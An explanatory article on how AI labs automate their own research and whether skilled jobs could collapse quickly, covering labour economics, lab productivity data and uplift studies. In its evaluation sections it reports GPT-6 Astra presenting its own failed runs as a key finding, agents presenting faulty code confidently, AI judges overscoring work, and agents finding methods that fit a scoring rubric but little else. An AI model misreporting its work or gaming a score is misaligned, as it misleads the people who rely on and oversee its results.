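# Automation of AI research and how fast jobs for skilled professionals could disappear

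## The argument and the terms it uses

AI research automation means using AI systems to build better AI. The systems write code, run experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Companies such as Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, already use their own systems for much of their programming and intend to use them for more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi reviews the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In Zvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to automate its own research, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

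Some people conclude from this that the technical and managerial staff of AI companies will become replaceable within a few years, that other skilled professions will follow soon after, and that workers will lose their bargaining power, perhaps while they still have their jobs. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, warns AI researchers that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours." Companies could then replace what are now the world's most expensive and irreplaceable workers with computer chips.

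The argument has six premises:

1. AI takes over research work at AI companies, beginning with code and ending with the choice of what to study.
2. Faster staff become unneeded staff. The companies employ fewer people instead of attempting more with the people they have.
3. Automated research speeds up AI progress.
4. The same systems can do other professional work, such as law, accountancy or consulting.
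5. Employers act on this quickly, within years and not decades.
6. Bargaining power falls, possibly before employment does.

Much of the public debate starts at the fourth premise. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a group of "alarmed" observers that includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek. They hold that AI will be able to do most tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, that employers will adopt it quickly, and that too few new jobs will appear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take several decades at least. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan expect AI to create more work than it removes. The six-premise version of the argument starts earlier, with the AI companies themselves, and this adds a reason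 to expect the change to be fast.

Each premise can be true even if the next is false. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Yet the company's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in that same month, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Headcount can't show whether Anthropic might have hired even more people without Claude, but automating work doesn't necessarily shrink a staff. Similarly, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI, which could happen without any lab dismissing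 anyone.

Companies could also stop needing staff even if AI progress doesn't speed up. A company might replace its researchers with software that does the same work for less money, while a shortage of chips keeps the research from going any faster.

Whether skill at AI research carries over to other professions is disputed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against the wider inference that AI with superhuman ability in every field would arrive shortly after research automation. One reason for doubt is that much of AI research is easy to score, while very little work in law or management is. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster, and the new version succeeds if it passes the correctness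 checks and beats the old time.

Even if the systems can do the other work, employers may be slow to adopt them. Tawil mentions licensing rules, the need for human checks where mistakes have serious consequences, and customers who prefer a person. Anthropic concedes that even AI able to build its own successors would not by itself immediately change how industry or markets function.

Bargaining power is a worker's ability to obtain pay, conditions or a say in decisions because the employer would lose by refusing. It can change independently of whether workers are replaced, because it depends on each side's outside option, meaning what the worker or the employer gets if the two fail to agree. *AI safety has 12 months left* makes a related point about safety researchers, whose threat to resign works only while the employer would struggle to fill the gap. An employer who cuts half a department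 may depend more than ever on the half that stays. Workers can also lose bargaining power when nobody is replaced. In a Fortune (2026) report on the union vote at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, current and former employees said their leverage had already eroded. They blamed cost-cutting, AI spending and layoffs across the technology industry, rather than AI doing their jobs. A loss of bargaining power is therefore poor evidence that the earlier premises hold.

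### Who works at an AI company

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) has the best description of the technical work, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. The interviews predate today's coding agents, so their forecasts are dated, but the tasks they list still have to be done, whether by people or by AI.

A research scientist reads other people's work, decides which question to pursue, plans experiments and interprets the results. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much depends on the planning, though it took up little of their time. A research engineer turns the plan into a working experiment by writing the code, assembling a dataset, changing part of a model's design and finding out why the code crashes. One interviewee estimated that a fairly complex method takes about five rounds of debugging. The two roles overlap a great deal, and at many companies one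 person does both.

Infrastructure engineers keep large numbers of chips working together on a training run. They allocate compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models), write the scripts that launch and monitor each run, and trace faults in the network or hardware. One of Owen's interviewees carefully maintained a spreadsheet of training jobs. Managers divide people and compute between projects, review work, hire, and decide what a team will build next. Sales staff find business customers, demonstrate the product and negotiate contracts. Some technical staff now work close to them. Jacobs's *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI* describes a plan to place specialists inside client organisations to steer how those clients adopt AI.

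Within each of these roles, the work also varies with seniority. At Anthropic, a new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and chooses how to reach it. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. An AI system that handles the first two kinds of work takes over many hours of work but does not do the most senior people's job.

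### Tasks, jobs and the speed of research

A task is a piece of work, such as fixing a bug, and a job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Owen notes from the economics literature that automation happens to tasks. A machine may do a whole task, help a worker do it faster, or lower the skill it requires. A job disappears when too little work remains in it to justify a salary, or when one person can take on the remaining work of several jobs.

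Exposure is therefore different from displacement. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement means that an occupation has fewer workers because AI does work they used to do. One well-known exposure study, which Tawil cites, found that GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and the software likely to be built around it could speed up more than half of the tasks done by each of over 46% of workers. Tawil treats such figures as an upper bound on automation. By contrast, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office, presents an exposure estimate as a number of jobs that could be replaced. It used ChatGPT to predict from federal job descriptions which tasks AI and automation could perform, and concluded that the technology could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including those of 64% of accountants.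 According to Owen, exposure ratings explained perhaps only 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation.

Researcher uplift and research pace are just as easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful output a researcher produces with AI than without it. Research pace is how fast a whole lab makes AI progress, which depends on compute as well as people. *Four views of AI automation* similarly separates the individual researcher from the lab.

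Uplift can be much larger than the increase in pace. Consider a hypothetical project that takes ten weeks, with five spent on staff work and five spent waiting for chips to finish training runs. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their work takes a week and a quarter, but the waiting still takes five weeks, so the project takes six and a quarter. Uplift is 4, but the pace is only 1.6 times what it was. Even if the staff work took no time, the pace would at most double. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports having already run into it, when Claude produced code faster than people could review it.

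The same distinction matters for full automation, the point at which an AI company's research would continue at about the same pace without its human research staff. Under this definition, the pace does not have to be fast.

In the ten-week example the waiting time never changes, but real researchers might respond by thinking harder and running fewer experiments. How far they can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A bakery can knead dough by hand or by machine, and when machines get cheaper it buys more of them and pays for fewer hours of kneading. Those two inputs have a high elasticity. Flour and ovens have a very low one, because a baker who has run out of flour gains nothing from another oven. More exactly, the elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a business uses when their relative price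 changes by one per cent. Spending shifts towards the input that has become cheaper if the elasticity is above one, and towards the other input if it is below one.

Automation lowers demand for labour by taking over tasks, and raises it by increasing output and creating new tasks. Which effect is larger depends chiefly on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. For the pace of research, the relevant elasticity is the one between research labour, human or artificial, and compute. The two elasticities can differ. If AI substitutes easily for researchers but research labour substitutes poorly for compute, AI companies could cut staff while progress barely sped up.

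### What would count as a collapse

A labour-market collapse is a large fall in employment, hiring or pay across an occupation, faster than workers can retrain or move. "Large" and "faster" need numbers, or almost any bad year will qualify. According to Senator Sanders's office, Amodei gave numbers in May 2025, when he warned of the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20% within one to five years. But an unemployment rate covers the whole economy, so it could stay low while one profession lost most of its jobs, and it does not measure pay cuts.

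Hiring, employment and pay can also move separately. A firm can leave vacancies unfilled long before it dismisses anyone, and pay can sink with everyone still at their desks. The thresholds below are this reference's own, and other choices would be defensible:

- Hiring has collapsed if the number of people an occupation takes on each year halves within two years and stays down for a third.
- Employment has collapsed if the number of people in the occupation falls by a third within five years.
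- Pay has collapsed if typical earnings, after inflation, fall by a fifth within five years.

Each fall is measured relative to the change across the whole workforce, and only the excess counts, so that ordinary recessions don't count. The hiring threshold allows an extra year because recruitment swings with interest rates and business confidence. If a career lasts forty years, retirement removes about 2.5% of an evenly aged workforce each year, or about 12% in five years. Retirement therefore couldn't account for employment falling by a third, even if nobody new entered the occupation. None of the thresholds identifies a cause, so an occupation could meet all three without AI having displaced anyone.

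American farm work shrank greatly without collapsing in this sense. According to the US Department of Agriculture, agriculture's share of the workforce was 41% in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. The share fell fastest from 1945 to 1970, by an average of about 24% every five years. That is less than a third, and it was slow enough that many farmers' children could go into other work instead of losing farm jobs in mid-career.

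Jobs in British cotton hand-loom weaving disappeared much faster. Tawil uses hand-weaving as a historical case of technology raising output without creating enough new demand for the workers it displaced. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that Britain had about 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in 1830, 123,000 in 1840, 60,000 in 1845 and 43,000 in 1850. The estimates are rough, but the fall of about half between 1840 and 1845 is far enough past the threshold to allow for considerable error.

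The weavers' pay collapsed long before their employment did. Wood estimates that average earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to a little over 8 in 1820, or roughly a quarter every five years, while the number of weavers was still rising. Few power looms were running in 1820, and much of the early fall in pay came from newcomers crowding into a trade that was quick to learn, so the weavers are not an example of machines causing both collapses.

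## What AI systems now do inside AI labs

Research at an AI lab consists of writing code, running experiments that someone has specified, and choosing what to work on. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the same work into more than 60 tasks under six headings: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Three categories are enough here because AI has taken over most of the coding and a good deal of the experimental work, but much less of the choosing.

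Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products. Anthropic published its main account in June 2026 while it was preparing to go public, as Fortune pointed out. It stood to gain if investors believed that Claude could do research. Anthropic disclosed many of the weaknesses of its measures, some in footnotes, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the code and the records of staff sessions are private.

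### Writing code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reacting to the results.) The 80% is probably a slight undercount, because Anthropic's method of tracing lines to Claude misses some and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The share seems to have kept rising, to more than 90% in September, though the two counts may not cover the same code.

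The share of code lines written by Claude doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what a change should do and another hour checking it, and Claude is still credited with every line. The figure also doesn't show how many attempts Claude needed, or whether anyone would otherwise have written the code by hand. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code each as they did in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

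To check whether the code solves the problem, Anthropic measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed, meaning that Claude clearly did what the engineer wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure in advance what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally have taken two to three days.

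However, the judge that decides which sessions succeeded is a Claude model, and AI judges can score work too highly. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, checked this on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects that human evaluators score. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, although it ranked the models correctly. Many of those projects were 3D models, floor plans and similar work that the judge couldn't inspect properly. Coding sessions are easier to judge because the record normally shows whether the engineer had to step in, but a session would still count as a success if the engineer missed a bug. The rise in Anthropic's success rate is therefore more credible than the rate itself, though the rise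 could partly reflect engineers learning which tasks to give Claude.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives lower figures. It estimates how often agents finish the company's researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers had also changed what they delegated, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes. The rates vary widely by type of work. The rates below for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian technology site ixbt.com's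 *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work at OpenAI | Estimated share finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
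| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The low rates for programming are compatible with Claude writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code. If an agent writes every line of a program but an engineer has to correct it along the way, the agent hasn't finished the program without help.

Some evidence from OpenAI doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several teams there held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that attendance fell during the year and that one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Presumably, researchers needed less help from their colleagues.

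Anthropic's most ambitious coding example is also its least controlled test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in November an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2, the company's newest general model, to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. The result boots on a laptop and has disk and network drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer. That is an impressive amount of working code from one request, but the model could draw on decades of published operating-system code. Anthropic also chose which project to publicise, so outsiders cannot tell how often such projects fail.

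### Running a specified experiment

The evidence that AI outperforms people is strongest on tasks where people give the AI both a goal and a way to score its results. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

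This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times as fast. How much a program can speed up depends on how inefficient it was at the start, and Anthropic tells readers to look at the improvement between models rather than the size of any one speedup. The human comparison stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show how far a researcher would get in a week. The task also suits AI unusually well, because an agent can test one change after another without needing a person to judge whether each one helped.

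OpenAI tests similar skills before it releases a model. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's descriptions of the five tests. In one, the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause. The others ask it to speed up a calculation on a chip, train a small language model faster, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build a model for a data competition. OpenAI chooses the problem in all five, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the model could choose good problems itself.

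OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring experiments as they run. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, its September release, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Checking finished results has proved harder. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's case studies of agents rewriting scientific software, the agents completed well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, and often presented faulty code with full confidence.

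In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, the agents had more freedom because they designed the experiments themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% accuracy, for instance, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

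Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings as they worked closed 97%, using 800 agent hours and about $18,000 of compute. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as much working time, so the result doesn't show that an agent gets more done per hour than a researcher. But the compute cost only about $22.50 per agent hour, so any large lab could afford the extra hours.

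A bigger problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents tested idea after idea against it. This kind of search can find methods that work on the test but on little else. Researchers also have to notice when the score no longer measures what the lab cares about, and the project didn't test whether agents could do that.

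### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic has tried to measure its models' judgement directly, using 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers took the session off course for a while. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

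The 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The company ran the same test on another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about the judge, which evidently doesn't always prefer the AI's answer. It also shows how much the choice of moments matters. A model that won 64% of the comparisons where researchers had gone wrong and 20% of the rest would win most comparisons overall only if researchers went wrong more than about two-thirds of the time.

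With so few moments, chance alone could move either main result by about eight points up or down. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of Claude's. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing which investigation to start.

The best evidence about larger decisions comes from OpenAI researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the researchers who work on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.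 Researchers working on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

People may forget a suggestion from a tool more easily than an idea of their own, so these accounts could understate what Codex contributed. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that someone had to review closely before the lab could try it at a larger scale.

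OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text. Agents may contribute more to planning than that share suggests, because planning also took up little of human researchers' time, according to Owen's interviewees, and a short plan can determine what thousands of lines of code are for.

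### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October. Each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for a human employee, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

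In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither model met the employee standard, although the two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The four other models it covered didn't meet the standard either.

The requirements a model misses may be the difficult ones, so the top score of 65% in October doesn't mean that Epoch could save 65% of the labour. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too short a limit on their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone relying on the report would have had to find the mistake, discard the finding and rerun the experiment, which might take longer than doing the work properly in the first place.

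Models can also cross the threshold suddenly. Epoch removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

Part of the gap between Epoch's results and Anthropic's 76% probably comes from who picks the tasks. Anthropic's engineers decide what to give Claude and can avoid work they expect it to do badly, while Epoch chose tasks its staff do regularly. Epoch's staff write, design graphics and analyse data rather than build frontier models, so the test is better evidence about skilled office work than about AI research. Its graders may have been strict because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs, but an AI judge might have been too generous, as one was on the Remote Labor Index.

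### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that OpenAI would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, the company said it had met the intern target. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

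OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and measured the result. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A month later, agents were finishing about a third of such tasks alone, and a task of a few days is several times longer. OpenAI's claim is fair on its own terms, since human interns need help too, but its system is still an assistant that needs supervision.

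OpenAI's researchers would rather have an AI assistant than a person for many tasks. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, said in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. In a later internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help along with a 2024 model. The poll was small, and researchers could sensibly prefer agents even if each one did worse work than the engineer, because agents are available at any hour and in as many copies as the budget allows.

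### When AI does the hours and a person decides

Suppose AI does 95% of the hours of work in a research job, while a person decides which question to study, whether to believe the results and when to give up. Whether AI has automated the job depends first on which hours the 95% refers to.

If the figure refers to all the hours that people and agents work, a lab can raise it just by running more agents. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. If the researcher also worked eight hours, agents did about 85% of the total. With 19 agent-days, agents would do 95%, even if the researcher still worked eight hours. eWeek similarly says that an earlier OpenAI figure, 3.1 agent-days for each human workday, measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

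Counting the hours the job took before AI is more useful. If a project that once took 40 hours of a researcher's time now takes two, AI has taken on 95% of the labour. This would be a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI does most of the work from a general request and a person corrects and approves it. It isn't full automation, because if the person left, the agents would keep working but might pursue a question that leads nowhere, and the research might slow down.

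Labs could test whether the person's approval is a formality by letting AI make the three decisions too and checking whether the research goes almost as well. Anthropic ran a small version of this experiment when it compared the next steps chosen by models with those chosen by researchers. Where the researchers had chosen well, the models rarely did better.

Anthropic argues that a lab could get far even if its AI systems lack good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A lab that can run enough experiments might therefore manage with mediocre choices about which ones to run. But experiments use compute, and Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than the company can pursue. When compute is limited, a bad choice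 does more harm because it takes the place of a better experiment.

A job can also survive while the number of people doing it shrinks. If the decisions on a project took two hours a week, one person could make them for 20 projects. But that person would also have to read the results and catch errors like the one in Epoch's pilot experiment, without having run any of the experiments. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. If checking and deciding together took eight hours a week per project, each person could handle only five projects. A lab that once had 20 researchers on 20 projects would then need four people instead of one for the same work, unless it used the saved time to start more projects.

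## How much more each researcher produces

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines researcher uplift with a hypothetical trade. Anthropic would give up all AI assistance, and in exchange its technical staff would do everything X times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Uplift is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. Having X times as many staff would be worth much less, because people who work in parallel have to coordinate and often need each other's results first.

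Nobody can directly observe how much more a researcher produces with AI, because the same person can't do the same month's work both with and without it. Lines of code are easy to count, but an AI system may write forty lines where a person would write twenty. Counting pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit to a shared codebase, can also mislead, because a programmer can split one change into three. Time saved and people's own estimates of their speed are better measures, but both tend to exceed the gain in useful output.

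### Time saved and value gained

Time saved can mislead because AI changes what people choose to do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each, the day's output becomes four documents and eight pull requests. There are now three reasonable answers to how much AI has helped:

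- The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so the engineer does the old tasks 1.33 times as fast.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the engineer does the new tasks 1.5 times as fast.
- The value of a day's work rises by a factor somewhere between those two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

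Researcher uplift is the gain in value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) covers the general case, where a person with a fixed number of hours decides how much of each task to do. Uplift is at least the speedup on the old mix of tasks, because the engineer could have kept that mix and done a third more of everything. It is at most the speedup on the new mix, because the engineer would not have chosen that mix without AI. Both bounds assume that people divide their time well and know which tasks AI speeds up. If they don't, these bounds can fail.

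The gap widens as AI improves. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the engineer does the old tasks 1.67 times as fast and the new ones 3 times as fast, but produces 2.24 times as much value. METR calls a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

Anthropic gives an example of how large the gap could be. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were probably worth having, but Anthropic counts them as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

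### Two trials with programmers

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem, because participants list their tasks before they know whether they may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

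Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The slowdown finding is out of date, because AI companies have since replaced those models several times. The programmers were also working on code they knew thoroughly, in projects with strict quality standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Their misjudgement still matters because most later evidence on uplift relies on people's impressions. These programmers were wrong about whether AI had helped at all, even though they had just done the work.

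METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, which is about 1.2 times as fast. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

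METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI then cuts the programmer's total time by a quarter. But if the programmer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial would show no gain.

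The trial had other faults. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working by hand. Some programmers abandoned tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR's "lower bound" therefore rests on a judgement that most of the errors made the estimate too low, and the true figure could still be lower. The estimate also applies to programmers using the tools of late 2025, before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview.

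### What people report

Surveys are easier to run than trials, and they can cover the staff of AI companies. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. For one measure of value, METR asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed should exceed value if people spend some of their time on Cadillac tasks.

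The survey's median respondent also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure describes the same months in which the first trial found a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial gives some reason to think people remember AI as more helpful than it was.

METR found more direct signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 or more to the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the trial, so they may have corrected for the usual error, possibly too far. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to do so.

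Anthropic's poll gave a higher number. In March 2026, 130 members of its research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have managed without any AI. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which ought to exclude Cadillac tasks. If the staff answered accurately, 4 would be closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, many of which they chose because AI made them quick.

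Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and partly because of METR's trial. Anthropic also reports in its safety documentation for Mythos Preview that individual answers varied widely. Staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The enthusiasm behind those claims could easily have affected the poll too.

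Responding to the poll, Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that uplift was about 1.55x, or about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this guess and, as an outsider, no access to Anthropic's records. He also expected that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. His criticism of the poll is stronger than his estimate. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained what it meant by productivity, and that a fourfold gain on current tasks would be much less impressive than a fourfold gain in everything.

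Staff reported still higher figures in later polls. In October, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these figures during an 11-week review of the company. It called the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and estimated that Anthropic's overall research pace had only about doubled.

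The rise in the polls from 4 to 12 probably reflects some real improvement, but we can't tell how much, because people may exaggerate more as AI makes more Cadillac tasks possible. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

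### The code behind Codex

Epoch AI studied merged code instead of relying on self-reports. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, so anyone can see what its engineers merged and when. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to write each pull request merged between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. It used the middle estimate for each one, then added up each day's hours for each of 41 core contributors.

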